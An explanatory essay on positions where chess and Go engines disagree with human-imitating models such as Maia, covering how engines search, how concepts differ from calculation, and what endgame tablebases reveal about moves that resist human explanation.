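# Deep Calculation or Transferable Concept: How to Read Disagreements Between Game Engines and Humans

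## Engines, human-imitating models and the positions where they disagree

A chess engine is a program that searches for the strongest move in a position and estimates who stands better. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and engines have since become far stronger than any human. A human-imitating model instead predicts the move that a player of a given rating would make, good or bad. A disagreement position is one in which a strong engine chooses a different move from the one a human-imitating model predicts. The engine's move may rest on an idea that people could learn and reuse, but it may also depend only on a long line of exact moves that nobody could calculate at the board, or be a mistake. Both kinds of program also exist for Go, where a disagreement may have any of the same explanations.

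Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, print a case of this kind. White's queen and rooks bear down on the kingside (the right half of the board, seen from White's chair), where the Black king stands weakened on the square f8. Most players, they write, would keep attacking with Rxh5, a rook capture. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays Qc1. The queen drops back to White's first row so that the pieces can regroup on the queenside, the other half of the board. This is slow, it eases the pressure on the king, and it gives Black time to reorganise. By the paper's account it is also the only plan that keeps White's advantage. (The human half of the comparison rests on the researchers' judgement of what most players would do, with no model's probability attached.)

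An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), adds part of AlphaZero's calculation. The main line runs to fifteen single moves, counting both sides, and ends with White better; two shorter branches cover other Black replies. Qc1 can therefore be explained by a phrase, "bring the pieces round to the queenside", which a player could use in other games, or by the fifteen moves, which are useful in this position and hardly anywhere else. It is hard to say which explanation is right, for reasons that depend on how engines choose their moves.

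### How a classical engine chooses

In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) describes the oldest engine design as a search function combined with an evaluation function. The search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and the evaluation function scores how good each position is. Alan Turing proposed this pairing in a 1952 paper, Deep Blue used it, and Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, still does.

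A rule called minimax connects the two. White chooses the move that leads to the highest score, assuming Black will reply with the move that leads to the lowest, and both sides are assumed to keep choosing this way at every later move. The engine scores the positions at the ends of the lines and passes the scores back up until each available move has a value. The resulting sequence of best moves for both sides is the principal variation.

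Search depth counts single moves, or plies. An engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2, then depth 3, a process programmers call iterative deepening. A forced mate in five takes depth 9, because it consists of five moves by the attacker and four replies. If the engine examined every legal move, "depth 9" would mean that it had checked every possible line of nine plies. But the Stockfish developers' FAQ puts the practical limit of such a search at about depth 8, maybe 10, so engines take shortcuts. Alpha-beta pruning is safe because it drops only branches that provably cannot change the answer. Other shortcuts can miss good moves, because the engine throws out moves that look poor and searches doubtful ones less deeply. It also follows checks and other forcing moves beyond the nominal depth.

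Stockfish skips most legal moves when it searches. If a search to depth $d$ visits $n$ positions, it considers an average of $n^{1/d}$ moves per ply. For Stockfish 15.1 at high depths, this average falls to about 1.5, in positions with twenty to forty legal moves. At depth 50, 1.5 moves per ply comes to roughly 640 million positions, while thirty would give a number with 74 digits. Because it skips so many moves, Stockfish sometimes misses a short mate until a high depth, when a plain minimax search would have found it much sooner. Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, warns that the depth counter has no simple connection to the depth actually searched. The counter is therefore best read as a measure of effort.

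The evaluation needs similar care. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a version of Stockfish that evaluated positions with a weighted sum of hand-made features such as material, pawn structure and king safety. The sum was reliable only in quiet positions, so the engine first played out any pending captures and checks. Later versions use a small neural network instead. Engines report the result in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), but the unit no longer has much to do with pawns. Stockfish's developers now set +1.00 at the point where the engine has a 50% chance of winning, and 0.00 is very nearly a certain draw. They fitted that scale to games Stockfish played against an equally strong copy of itself, so it doesn't measure what a lead of 100 centipawns is worth between two club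 players.

### Policy, value and tree search

AlphaZero does without the hand-made parts. A single neural network takes the position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives each legal move a probability, and $v$ estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). People usually speak of a policy network and a value network, even when a single network produces both outputs, as it does here. Neither output involves search.

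Search comes on top, as Monte Carlo tree search. The program runs many simulations from the current position. In each one it walks down the tree of moves explored so far, and at every position it takes the move $a$ with the highest score under a rule that Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, sets out. In a shorter notation, the score is

$$\text{score}(a) = Q_a + c \cdot P_a \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + N_a}$$

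$Q_a$ is the average value found so far in the positions searched after move $a$, $P_a$ is the policy network's probability for that move, $N_a$ is the number of visits to it, $N$ is the total number of visits to all the moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new position, the value network estimates its value, and the program adds this estimate to the averages for the moves that led there. When the simulations run out, the program plays the most visited move.

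The second term of the rule is larger for moves with a high policy probability and shrinks as a move's visits accumulate. A move to which the policy network gives a probability of one in a thousand therefore gets very few visits at first, and can be chosen only if the positions that follow it keep scoring well. In that case, the search has overturned the network's initial ranking. In other cases, the network ranks the surprising move first from the start, and the search merely confirms it.

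Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, yet AlphaZero lost none of the 100 games between them. One reason they give for why such a selective search can work is that averaging over many positions tends to cancel the network's errors, whereas minimax passes the largest error up to the top of the search tree. The risk is that Monte Carlo tree search, which deliberately leaves out some moves, may miss a deep attack that begins with a harmless-looking one. Plaat recalls that generations of programmers learned to try every move for this reason.

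How AlphaZero learned also matters for interpreting its moves. After each game against itself, training pushed $v$ towards the actual result and $\mathbf{p}$ towards the share of visits that each move had received in the search. The policy network thus learns to predict the results of earlier searches. It may later rank a move first without any search, even if that move once took hundreds of simulations to find.

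### Predicting the human move

A human-imitating model can have the same two outputs, but its training target is different. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced the Maia models and aimed to match the moves that people at different skill levels make. CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, measured how likely the program is to play the same move as the player in a position from a real game.

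*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, the newest of these models. It was trained on blitz games (a few minutes per player) played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The model receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. It encodes each rating as a mix of two learned representations, "weak" at 0 and "strong" at 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% weak and 30% strong. It then gives a probability for every move and a forecast of the result. Its top choice matches the move played 57.1% of the time. The forecast is for a game between people with those ratings, so it can't replace an engine's evaluation.

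### Counting a disagreement

Three things describe a disagreement position: the engine's move, the probability the human-imitating model gives that move, and the evaluation gap. The gap is the engine's evaluation of its own move minus its evaluation of the human move the model predicts, both from the point of view of the player to move. In an example with invented numbers, White is to play and the model is set to a rating of 1900.

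| Move | Model's probability | Engine's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Rook takes a pawn | 62% | +0.15 |
| Knight to the centre | 21% | +0.10 |
| Queen retreats | 0.4% | +0.95 |
| All other moves together | 16.6% | +0.05 or lower |

The engine chooses the queen retreat, while the model predicts the capture. The engine rates the retreat 80 centipawns higher, and the model predicts that about four players in a thousand would find it. If the engine rated the retreat at +0.20 instead, the two programs would still disagree, but the gap would be only 5 centipawns, and a little more searching might reverse the order. If the gap stayed at 80 centipawns but the model gave the retreat a 35% probability, they would also still disagree, but about a third of players would be expected to make the engine's move anyway.

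The bare definition of disagreement covers many positions. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues found that Stockfish's move matched the human player's only about 38% of the time. Researchers looking for instructive cases therefore have to set thresholds for the probability and the gap, and their choice determines which positions they find.

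Measuring disagreement can introduce errors. Stockfish's developers advise against asking for several candidate moves, because the extra work makes the engine evaluate the best move less accurately. Carlson compares Maia-3's probabilities with Stockfish's scores, but only for the sixteen moves that Maia-3 ranks highest. This loses little when the aim is to predict strong players' moves, since the move played was among the sixteen in 99.9% of decisions at ratings from 2500 to 2800. But someone collecting positions where engines and humans disagree would miss the most extreme ones, because moves ranked seventeenth or lower get no Stockfish score.

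Some disagreements follow a pattern. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) paired Maia with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. The pair played Stockfish by choosing at random between their two recommendations. Where these differed, Leela recommended flanking moves, which start and finish within the three files nearest one edge of the board, more often than Maia did. Earlier work had found that people spot moves in the centre more easily than moves on the flanks, which suggests that part of the disagreement has a common cause. The pattern doesn't show whether a particular flank move, such as a rook lift on the a-file, is good for a reason worth learning.

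The best-known disagreement comes from Go. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, and its 37th move in the second game astonished the commentators. According to Google Arts & Culture, AlphaGo had calculated a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a player would choose that move. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played a 78th move that helped him win that game and had the same one-in-ten-thousand probability, according to *AlphaGo*, Google DeepMind's page on the program's history.

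### From a disagreement to a lesson

Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of an engine's superiority: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge that people already have, and knowledge that people lack. They set the first aside and study the other two, which they group together as "superhuman knowledge". That choice suits a study that went on to teach AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters, but it does not sort individual positions, since a surprising move looks the same on the board whichever source it came from. The sources also overlap. In the earlier version of their paper, Schut and colleagues grant that a machine cannot pass its computing capacity to a person, but add that this capacity may produce new ideas that people can learn.

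Someone who looks at a disagreement position and concludes "there is something here for people to learn" relies on four premises:

1. The engine's move really is better.
2. The model's low probability for it shows that people lack something.
3. The move is better for a reason that recurs in other positions.
4. People can learn that reason.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who is 80% sure of each one, given the ones before it, should be only about 41% sure that all four are true.

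The evaluation gap is evidence of whether the move is better, though an engine that prunes most of the tree can be wrong. The model's probability is only indirect evidence of what people lack. Lee Sedol found move 78, which was as improbable as AlphaGo's move 37, and strong players sometimes reject the best move on purpose. Schut and colleagues note that people often simplify a winning position to reduce risk, or complicate a drawn one in the hope that the opponent will make a mistake. A player who rejects Qc1 for an easier game may fully understand the move.

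Neither number shows the reason for the move. A gap of 80 centipawns could come from a principle about where queens belong or from one capture that happens to work on the twelfth ply. Other evidence is needed to tell whether the reason recurs and whether anyone can learn it: what happens as the search goes deeper, which move the network prefers before any search, whether the verdict holds under different settings, and whether people who study the position then do better on new ones.

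This difference matters in practice to a learner. Schut and colleagues want machines to teach the principles behind their decisions. In their earlier version they give the example of medicine, where an accurate diagnostic system is useful, but doctors who understood its reasons could apply them to their own cases. CSSLab points out that the vast majority of positions in real chess games occur only once. A player who memorises the fifteen moves that begin with Qc1 will almost certainly never get to play them, but a sound rule for when to give up an attack and regroup could help in the next game.

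## What counts as a concept and what counts as calculation

Long before engines existed, chess players hoped that the reason for one move would help them choose another. In 1889 Wilhelm Steinitz, the first official world champion, argued that analysis should rest on general ideas and on "reasoning by analogies of positions", as Ciancarini and Pareschi recount in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026). Schut and colleagues make this hope testable. They define a concept as a "unit of knowledge". It is knowledge because it helps someone solve a task, and a unit because it contains nothing irrelevant. For example, anyone who grasps what a beak is can use that concept to identify birds. They test whether something is a concept by checking whether another person or program can learn it and then do better on new tasks.

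In chess, a transferable concept is a compact idea, learned from some positions, that helps a player choose better moves in new ones. The idea must be compact, so a list of positions with their answers doesn't count, and the positions must be new, so the player can't just recall the moves. Almost any practice helps a little, so "better" should mean better than the same player would do after an equal amount of study of unrelated positions. Whether an idea qualifies also depends on who is learning it. An idea that one neural network can pass to another may not help a grandmaster, and one that helps a grandmaster may not help a club player.

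Schut and colleagues call a concept static if a single position is enough to show it, as with an advantage in space, and dynamic if it appears only over a sequence of positions. They compare this to a car, which can be on the highway at a given instant but can accelerate only over time. Regrouping the pieces towards the queenside, the idea behind Qc1, is dynamic. A player has to look at least a few plies ahead to see it, so using a concept can still require calculation.

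### Motifs, memorised moves, rules of thumb and labels

A tactical motif is a recurring arrangement of pieces, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. In *Towards the Automatic Synthesis of Interpretable Chess Tactics*, Krishnan and Martens (2022) wrote seven motifs as logical rules, each of which suggests a move when a position fits its pattern. On 325,830 positions from online games, the rule for forking the king and another piece applied 32% of the time. Measured against Stockfish's preferred moves, its suggestions scored worse than random legal moves, with an average error of 676 compared with 328. The comparison is rough, since Stockfish looked only one ply ahead and the score adds up the errors of as many as three suggestions per position. The result is still plausible, because a knight can fork a king and a rook and then be captured on the next move. Having the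 concept of a fork means knowing roughly when a fork is worth playing, as well as recognizing the motif.

Memorised moves are a different kind of knowledge. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) separate knowledge with many uses, such as principles and motifs, from knowledge that applies to exactly one situation. Their main example of single-use knowledge is the opening, where players memorise long sequences of moves. From 76,562 games played in 2008, they estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. They describe this stock as compiled search, because a player can learn the results of many people's decades of work without repeating it. A master may therefore play an excellent twelfth move without calculating it or knowing a reason for it that would help in other positions.

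A rule of thumb comes closer to being a concept. "Keep attacking an exposed king" is compact and often helps in new positions, so on a generous reading it passes the test. But it applies in the same way wherever a king is exposed, whereas a concept includes enough of the reason for a player to notice an exception. In disagreement positions, the predicted human move is often the one that follows from a rule of thumb. In the Qc1 position, for example, the rule about exposed kings leads to Rxh5. Schut and colleagues report that the concepts they found in AlphaZero often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles, so a player using such a concept would have to know when the principle doesn't apply.

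A label counts as a concept only if a person who has learned it can look at a new position, with the engine switched off, and choose a better move than before. Calling twenty surprising engine moves "deep regrouping" does not explain them if the label doesn't help a player find a good move in a twenty-first position. Names can help, though. Ciancarini and Pareschi credit Aron Nimzowitsch, writing in the 1920s, with organising ideas such as the blockade and the outpost into knowledge that players could use deliberately, though many of the ideas were already present in earlier play. A good explanation also has to distinguish the chosen move from its rival. "White's pieces are active" does not explain White's choice if they would be just as active after the rejected move. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) therefore looks for features that become true after one move and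 not after the other.

### What a calculation has to prove

A move is calculation-dependent if nobody can show that it is better than the alternatives without working through specific variations. A strong move alone isn't enough to tell whether the player calculated it. This is why Ciancarini and Pareschi, who sorted 84 groups of chess studies by the kind of reasoning the studies examined, coded pattern recognition, calculation and planning separately and did not accept good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead or planning.

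To prove that move A is better than move B, White needs a lower bound on the value of A and an upper bound on the value of B. White gets the first by finding a good answer to every reply Black might make to A, and the second by finding one good reply for Black to everything White might try after B. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, A is better. Each line in the proof can stop at a position that the player can judge without looking further.

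The size of such a proof depends on how many choices the other side has. Consider only the floor under A, and suppose Black has three plausible replies at each turn. White needs to prepare just one answer to each. The first four plies then look like this:

```
White plays A
├── reply 1 ── White's answer ── 3 further replies
├── reply 2 ── White's answer ── 3 further replies
└── reply 3 ── White's answer ── 3 further replies
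```

There are already nine lines, and the number triples each time Black moves. If every Black reply were forced, there would be only one line.

| Length | Positions to examine if every reply is forced | Lines with three replies each time | Positions in those lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 plies | 4 | 9 | 16 |
| 10 plies | 10 | 243 | 484 |
| 20 plies | 20 | 59,049 | 118,096 |

At 20 plies Black has had ten turns, which gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ lines. Three replies is realistic, because Gobet and Charness (2006), in *Expertise in Chess*, assume that masters can narrow their options to three or four plausible moves at each point. They also cite an estimate that moderately skilled players generate about four moves of analysis a minute. At that rate, the forced line would take five minutes and the branching proof more than 20 days without a break.

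Long lines and broad trees are therefore hard for different reasons. To follow a long forced line, a player has to picture the board accurately after each imagined move, which is difficult but possible with patience. A broad tree may have far too many lines to follow, even if none of them is hard on its own.

The size of the proof also depends on what the player already knows. If a master can tell at ply 6 that a position is winning, the tree in the example ends after three Black turns and has 27 lines. A beginner who can't tell may have to continue to checkmate. So the same move can depend heavily on calculation for one person and hardly at all for another, and learning a concept is one way to go from the first situation to the second. Choosing the three "plausible" replies also takes knowledge, because Black probably had about thirty legal moves, and the proof fails if one of the dismissed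 moves was good.

### The entropy of an engine's main line

Marc Barthelemy, a physicist, has proposed a way to put a number on the difficulty of following an engine's principal variation. In *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (Barthelemy, 2025), the calculation starts from the gap $\Delta(i)$ between the engine's evaluations of the best and second-best moves at each ply $i$. It assumes that a player choosing between those two moves finds the better one with probability

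$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-|\Delta(i)|/\Delta_0}}$$

Here $\Delta_0$ stands for the player's skill. It is the size of difference, in centipawns, that the player can reliably notice, and Barthelemy sets it at 10 for experts, 50 for intermediate players and 100 for beginners. The chance of finding every move in a line of $n$ plies, for both sides, is the product of these probabilities. The entropy of the line, measured in bits, is

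$$S = -\log_2 \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2\left(1 + e^{-|\Delta(i)|/\Delta_0}\right)$$

A ply adds almost nothing to $S$ when one move is far better than the next, and one bit when the two best moves are equal. $S$ therefore runs from 0, when every choice is clear, to $n$, when the two best moves are equal at every ply. Barthelemy looks at lines of 8 plies and sets the threshold for difficulty at 4 bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, which he considers manageable.

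A long forced line can have low entropy. If the best move is 300 centipawns ahead at each of 20 plies, the total is 1.4 bits even at the beginner setting. If the two best moves are 10 centipawns apart at each of 8 plies, the total is 7.4 bits for a beginner and 3.6 for an expert. Entropy depends much more on how close the choices are than on how long the line is, so a player who wants to know how far ahead to look has to count the plies separately.

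Barthelemy applied the measure to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. About 64% of the positions were within 100 centipawns of equality. Lines above 4 bits were most common in this range at the expert setting, with a sharp peak around an even score. At the beginner and intermediate settings, they were common almost everywhere between −400 and +400 centipawns. Barthelemy concludes that an engine's evaluation often has limited practical value for a human player, who may be unable to find the moves that justify it.

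The conclusion is plausible, but it comes from the formula, not from watching beginners try to follow the lines. Elite players played all 100 games, and the "beginner" results come from the same positions with a larger $\Delta_0$. The measure also considers only two moves per ply, so a choice among ten equally good moves counts the same as a choice between two. Close choices are not always a burden either, since White can play either of two equally good continuations but must have an answer to each good defence by Black.

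A more serious problem for disagreement positions is that the formula assumes a move far better than its rivals is easy to find. In the invented example from the previous section, the queen retreat was 80 centipawns better than the next move. By Barthelemy's formula, an expert would find it 99.97% of the time and a beginner 69%. The human-imitating model in that example, set to a rating of 1900, gave it a probability of 0.4%. Low entropy shows that one move stands out at each ply after an engine search, but people at the board may never consider that move.

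### How far people look ahead

The most detailed recent measurements come from a simpler game than chess. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) used a version of four-in-a-row on a 4-by-9 board. Because nobody can directly observe how far ahead a person is thinking, they built a program that searches a tree of moves, sometimes overlooks things, and makes human-like mistakes. They then adjusted its settings to best predict each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the principal variation in the fitted program's tree.

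In the best fit, most people planned 4 to 6 plies deep. When 30 people played over five sessions, their average depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, and it also rose with experience among 1,000 users of a mobile version. Of the 90 rating points the laboratory players gained, the analysis attributes 36 to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. In another experiment, players with more time per move planned deeper but didn't play better, apparently because they also overlooked more.

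The figure of 4 to 6 probably overstates how far ahead people consciously look. It is higher than participants reported, and it falls when the program can stop searching once its decision is unlikely to change. People also plan later moves more loosely than the first few. Complete beginners may hardly look ahead at all. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, asked more than 1,000 people about 121 board games, almost all new to the participants. A model that looked one step ahead matched their judgements of a game's fairness better than one that searched to a depth of about 5.

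In some older chess studies, players thought aloud. In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave 48 Swiss players the same position and up to 30 minutes to choose a move.

| Group | Rating | Average depth (plies) | Average number of positions considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masters | 2200–2450 | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Experts | 2000–2200 | 4.6 | 58.3 |
| Class A | 1800–2000 | 3.7 | 56.8 |
| Class B | 1600–1800 | 2.9 | 33.9 |

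Masters looked somewhat deeper on average than the weaker players, though only the difference from class B was statistically reliable. They also considered fewer first moves, an average of 3.2 against 6.5 for class A. The masters' longest lines averaged 9.1 plies, but the longest line of all, 23 plies, came from a class A player, so length alone did not indicate strength. Players may not say aloud everything they see, and a single position can't represent chess as a whole.

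Players can also exceed these averages. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used deliberately complex positions and found that strong masters searched much more than earlier studies had suggested, sometimes ten times as much. But Gobet also cites a study of tactical positions by Pertti Saariluoma, in which an international master and a grandmaster examined 23 positions on average, while ordinary masters examined 52. The best players seem to search only as much as they need to. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* found something similar outside chess, in puzzles where people collected gems. Their first plans generally went as deep as the puzzle required, from one step to eight.

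A forced line of 20 plies is therefore longer than most that anyone has recorded, but a player may still be able to calculate it. A proof with three replies at every turn is much less feasible. Gobet and Charness report that players rarely consider more than a hundred positions before choosing a move, and even a thousand would be less than one per cent of the 118,096 in the example.

### Three hard cases

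In a smothered mate, a knight gives checkmate to a king whose own pieces block every escape. In the best-known version, White sacrifices the queen on a square next to the king, a rook has to capture it, and the knight delivers mate. The sequence is three plies long and Black's reply is forced, so a player can calculate it in seconds. It is also a concept, because the same idea wins many different games.

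Learning the concept is harder than its simplicity suggests. Gobet and Charness describe an experiment by Didierjean, Cauzinille-Marmèche and Savina, who taught novices with examples of smothered mates. What the novices learned transferred only narrowly. They could solve problems that looked like the examples, but not problems that needed the abstract principle behind them. In other work by Saariluoma, strong players tended to choose a familiar solution and miss a shorter, less typical one. Knowing a pattern can help a player find a move quickly, but the player still has to check that the move works in this position and that nothing better is available.

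Suppose White plays a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check, and its benefit appears only 15 moves later. Because nothing forces Black's replies, the tree of variations is likely to be broad as well as long. Three replies at each of 15 turns would give more than 14 million lines, so no human could prove the move correct by calculation. The move may still rest on a concept. If the queen reaches a better square against almost any defence, that one idea explains why the move works in most of those lines, and it may apply in another game. If the queen merely happens to guard a square that matters on move 15 of one particular line, no such general explanation exists. An engine's principal variation can look the same in both cases, because it shows only one line.

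It helps to look at lines other than the principal variation. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* scores an explanation by whether its motifs, such as a passed pawn or a restricted piece, also hold in continuations that weren't used to find them. If White's advantage keeps taking the same form whatever Black does, the reason is probably more general than a single variation. But this is evidence about only one starting position. To show that the idea transfers, someone would still have to find that it applies in different positions and test whether players who know it choose better moves there.

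The last case is an idea that works in exactly one position. Schut and colleagues say that their method for finding concepts also produces some "non-generalisable concepts" of this kind, which they try to filter out. Under the definition used here, these are not transferable concepts. But a move that works only once doesn't necessarily depend heavily on calculation. The proof may take three plies, or it may take a computer weeks, as with some moves in endgame tablebases, the complete tables of results for positions with few pieces. A player who has memorised the answer can use it without calculating because someone else has already done the work, but the proof is no shorter. It is also hard to show that an idea works only once, since other positions where it applies may not have turned up yet.

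"Concept" refers to whether the reason for a move recurs, and "calculation" refers to how much someone has to check before trusting the move. A move can score high or low on both.

| | Little to check | Much to check |
|---|---|---|
| **The reason recurs** | A smothered mate | A quiet regrouping that works against most defences but needs checking against many |
| **The reason does not recur** | A three-ply trick that depends on an accident of the position | An exact endgame move that holds only against a long list of replies |

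## Endgame tables and moves without an explanation

Endgame tablebases provide the best examples of chess moves that are certainly right but that nobody can explain. When an ordinary engine plays a surprising move, it may be wrong. There is almost no chance of this with a tablebase, because it takes every legal continuation into account. The remaining questions are whether the move has a reason that recurs in other positions and whether people can learn it.

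### Building a table backwards from checkmate

Ken Thompson, the Bell Laboratories programmer behind the Unix operating system, built one of the first of these tables, for king and queen against king and rook. (White has the queen throughout this section.) Friedel (2018), in *How God plays chess*, passes on Thompson's explanation of the method:

1. List every legal position with these four pieces.
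2. Mark with 0 every position in which Black is in checkmate.
3. Take back one White move from each of those. This gives the positions in which White can mate at once. Mark them 1.
4. Find the positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a marked position. Mark them 2.
5. Carry on in the same way until no new position gets a mark.

If $d(p)$ is the number of plies from position $p$ to the end, and $p'$ stands for the positions one move later, the rule is

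$$d(p) = \begin{cases} 1 + \min d(p') & \text{White to move} \\ 1 + \max d(p') & \text{Black to move} \end{cases}$$

White takes the quickest route to a win, and Black delays it as long as possible. White can't force a win from a position that never gets a number. Thompson's mainframe took half a day to finish the computation, and the longest win took 31 moves.

*Using Knowledge about the Opponent in Game-Tree Search* (Jansen, 1992) uses a version of the table that stops counting once White can capture the rook. It covers about 2 million arrangements of the pieces and gives each one number for White to move and another for Black to move. To play from it, a program looks up the number that follows each legal move and picks the lowest for White or the highest for Black. The table holds only these numbers, so it doesn't record a plan, or even that the enemy king is near the edge of the board.

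Few plans are apparent in the numbers either. Jansen's chart keeps three pieces fixed and shows, for each square, how long White would need to win with the queen there. The win is generally quicker when the queen gives check, but most of the values look random. A few have short explanations. On g7, for instance, the queen can't easily stop the rook from checking. For many others, Jansen sees no explanation "short of presentation of a large portion of the search tree".

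An endgame table can be wrong, because the program that generates it can have bugs. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) say in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* that the only known way to validate a table is to build a second one from scratch and compare them. The "best" move also depends on what the table counts. Andrist and Haworth point out in *Deeper model endgame analysis* that the quickest route to mate and the quickest route to winning a piece can begin with different moves. The verdict of win, draw or loss is the same either way.

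A table also gives the exact evaluation gap. A player's move either throws away the win or keeps it and wastes a whole number of moves. Jansen measured wasted moves because strong players almost never throw away this particular win.

### Strong players against the table

Before the tables existed, players thought that queen against rook was easy. Jansen cites a 1977 manual in which the grandmaster Luděk Pachman called it simple for anyone who knew the correct method. That year, Hans Berliner, a former world champion of correspondence chess, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, tried to beat Thompson's table at a conference in Toronto and failed repeatedly. They then wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but could not learn them from the program or from Thompson. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* reprints this account by Donald Michie, a British AI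 researcher.

Walter Browne, a grandmaster and several times US champion, played a more formal match. (Jansen dates it to 1977, Andrist and Haworth to 1979.) Thompson's program Belle defended with the table, and Browne had two hours and 50 moves to win from a position that takes 31 moves with perfect play, so he could waste up to 19. In the first game he wasted 23 and would have needed 54 moves. After a week of intensive preparation, he tried again from practically the same position, rotated on the board. He wasted exactly 19 moves and won on move 50.

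The two games are weak evidence that a week of study was enough for Browne to learn the ending. He made 12 inaccurate moves in each game, and those in the second set him back only slightly less. Jansen found that the games ran a similar course for the first 31 moves. He thinks Browne was perhaps slightly lucky to reach a repeating pattern of moves that led straight to the win. Most of the mistakes in both games came when the win was 14 to 20 moves away.

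Friedel also describes some informal trials. Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov tried the ending together on his computer in a tournament press room, in a hurry, and couldn't win. Peter Leko, aged 14 and a guest at Friedel's house, failed one evening, thought about the ending in bed in the dark, and beat the computer at breakfast with flawless play. This is only an anecdote, and Friedel doesn't say how many positions Leko played. Still, Leko had no table to consult overnight, so whatever he found must have been compact enough to work out and remember in his head. A later version of the article, ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, reports that Artur Yusupov, another world-class grandmaster, also failed.

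The ending had seemed easy because human defenders also made mistakes. Jansen examined 24 master games that reached it, and the queen won every time. Measured against the table, the players with the queen wasted 0.72 moves per turn, but their opponents gave away 0.83, so the win came slightly faster than with perfect play on both sides. Against a perfect defence, the players with the queen would progress by only 0.28 moves per turn, so 50 moves would be enough only for positions within about 14 moves of the win.

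### How familiar rules mislead

Jansen also had seven people, from club players to an international master, play the side with the queen against programs that could consult the table. They won 2 of 36 games. That understates their ability, since many games stopped after ten or twenty moves, so their rate of error is more telling. A player who wastes more than one move per turn is getting further from the win, and even the masters averaged 1.03. ChipTest, a chess computer that nominally searched 9 plies ahead, averaged 0.88 and won six of its seven games.

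The international master read some endgame books partway through. Afterwards, 40% of his moves were inaccurate, down from 48%, and he wasted 0.91 moves per turn, down from 1.08. With so few games, either change could have been due to chance.

The players' ideas about this ending worked in some positions and failed in others. One was the habit of giving check, which Jansen counted as helpful in a position if a check was more likely than a random legal move to be the fastest way to win. A check was possible in about three quarters of the positions at least three moves from the win, and there it helped 58% of the time. The benefit came when the win was less than 10 moves away or more than 28. In between, checking was more often unhelpful. Attacking the rook, another favourite, helped in only about a third of the positions more than 10 moves from the win. Players rarely found moves that put Black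 in zugzwang, where every available move worsens Black's position, although these moves were usually excellent.

Jansen suggests that people learned these habits from playing other people. A threat is worth making against someone who might overlook it, but it doesn't help against an endgame table. In other positions where engines and humans disagree, the human move may likewise be a sensible response to human opponents even when it is inferior against perfect play.

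The habits were regular enough for a program to exploit. Jansen wrote one that modelled its opponent as preferring checks and attacks, a crude forerunner of the human-imitating models. It sometimes played a slightly inferior defence to reach a position where those preferences would lead the opponent to a slower move. In one game, its king was in check and had two reasonable squares. The best move would have left White 19 moves from the win, with five equally fast replies. The program played the other move, which left White 18 moves away but with only one fastest reply, a quiet king move. The international master playing White made an immediate threat with the queen instead, and wasted four moves.

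In a first series of games, this approach raised the average number of moves players wasted per turn from 0.99 to 1.36, although the program lost slightly more through its own concessions than it gained. In many disagreements in this ending, the human move is easier to explain than the correct one because it follows a known habit, while the correct move may have no explanation shorter than the variations.

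### Endings that may be beyond human concepts

Michie and Hayes-Michie call the extreme case an "ultra-complex domain", one so complex that either no effective human concepts for it exist or experts cannot construct them. They first suspected that the endgame of two bishops against a knight was such a domain. Thompson supplied a complete table, and A. J. Roycroft, whom they call the world's foremost endgame scholar, studied the ending and later took a test. They credited him with at least partial mastery, though he couldn't master all of it.

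A model by Andrist and Haworth gives some idea of what Roycroft was up against. They imagine a player who knows nothing about chess except the table's numbers, and who picks a winning move that leaves $d$ moves to go with a probability proportional to

$$(d + 1)^{-c}$$

At $c = 0$ the player chooses moves at random, and as $c$ grows, play approaches perfection. At $c = 20$, the player is about 39% as likely to choose a move that leaves 21 moves to go as one that leaves 20. Browne's play corresponded to a $c$ of about 19, the highest the researchers had measured in a fallible player. From a position 31 moves from the win, a player with $c = 20$ needs 97 moves on average with queen against rook. With two bishops against a knight, the average is 3,444 moves.

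Most of that difference comes from how little separates good moves from slightly worse ones in the bishop ending. The difference doesn't measure how hard the ending is to understand, because the imaginary player has no understanding of it. Roycroft's partial mastery is better evidence on that point, although it comes from only one person's study, and it counts against the idea that the ending has no human concepts.

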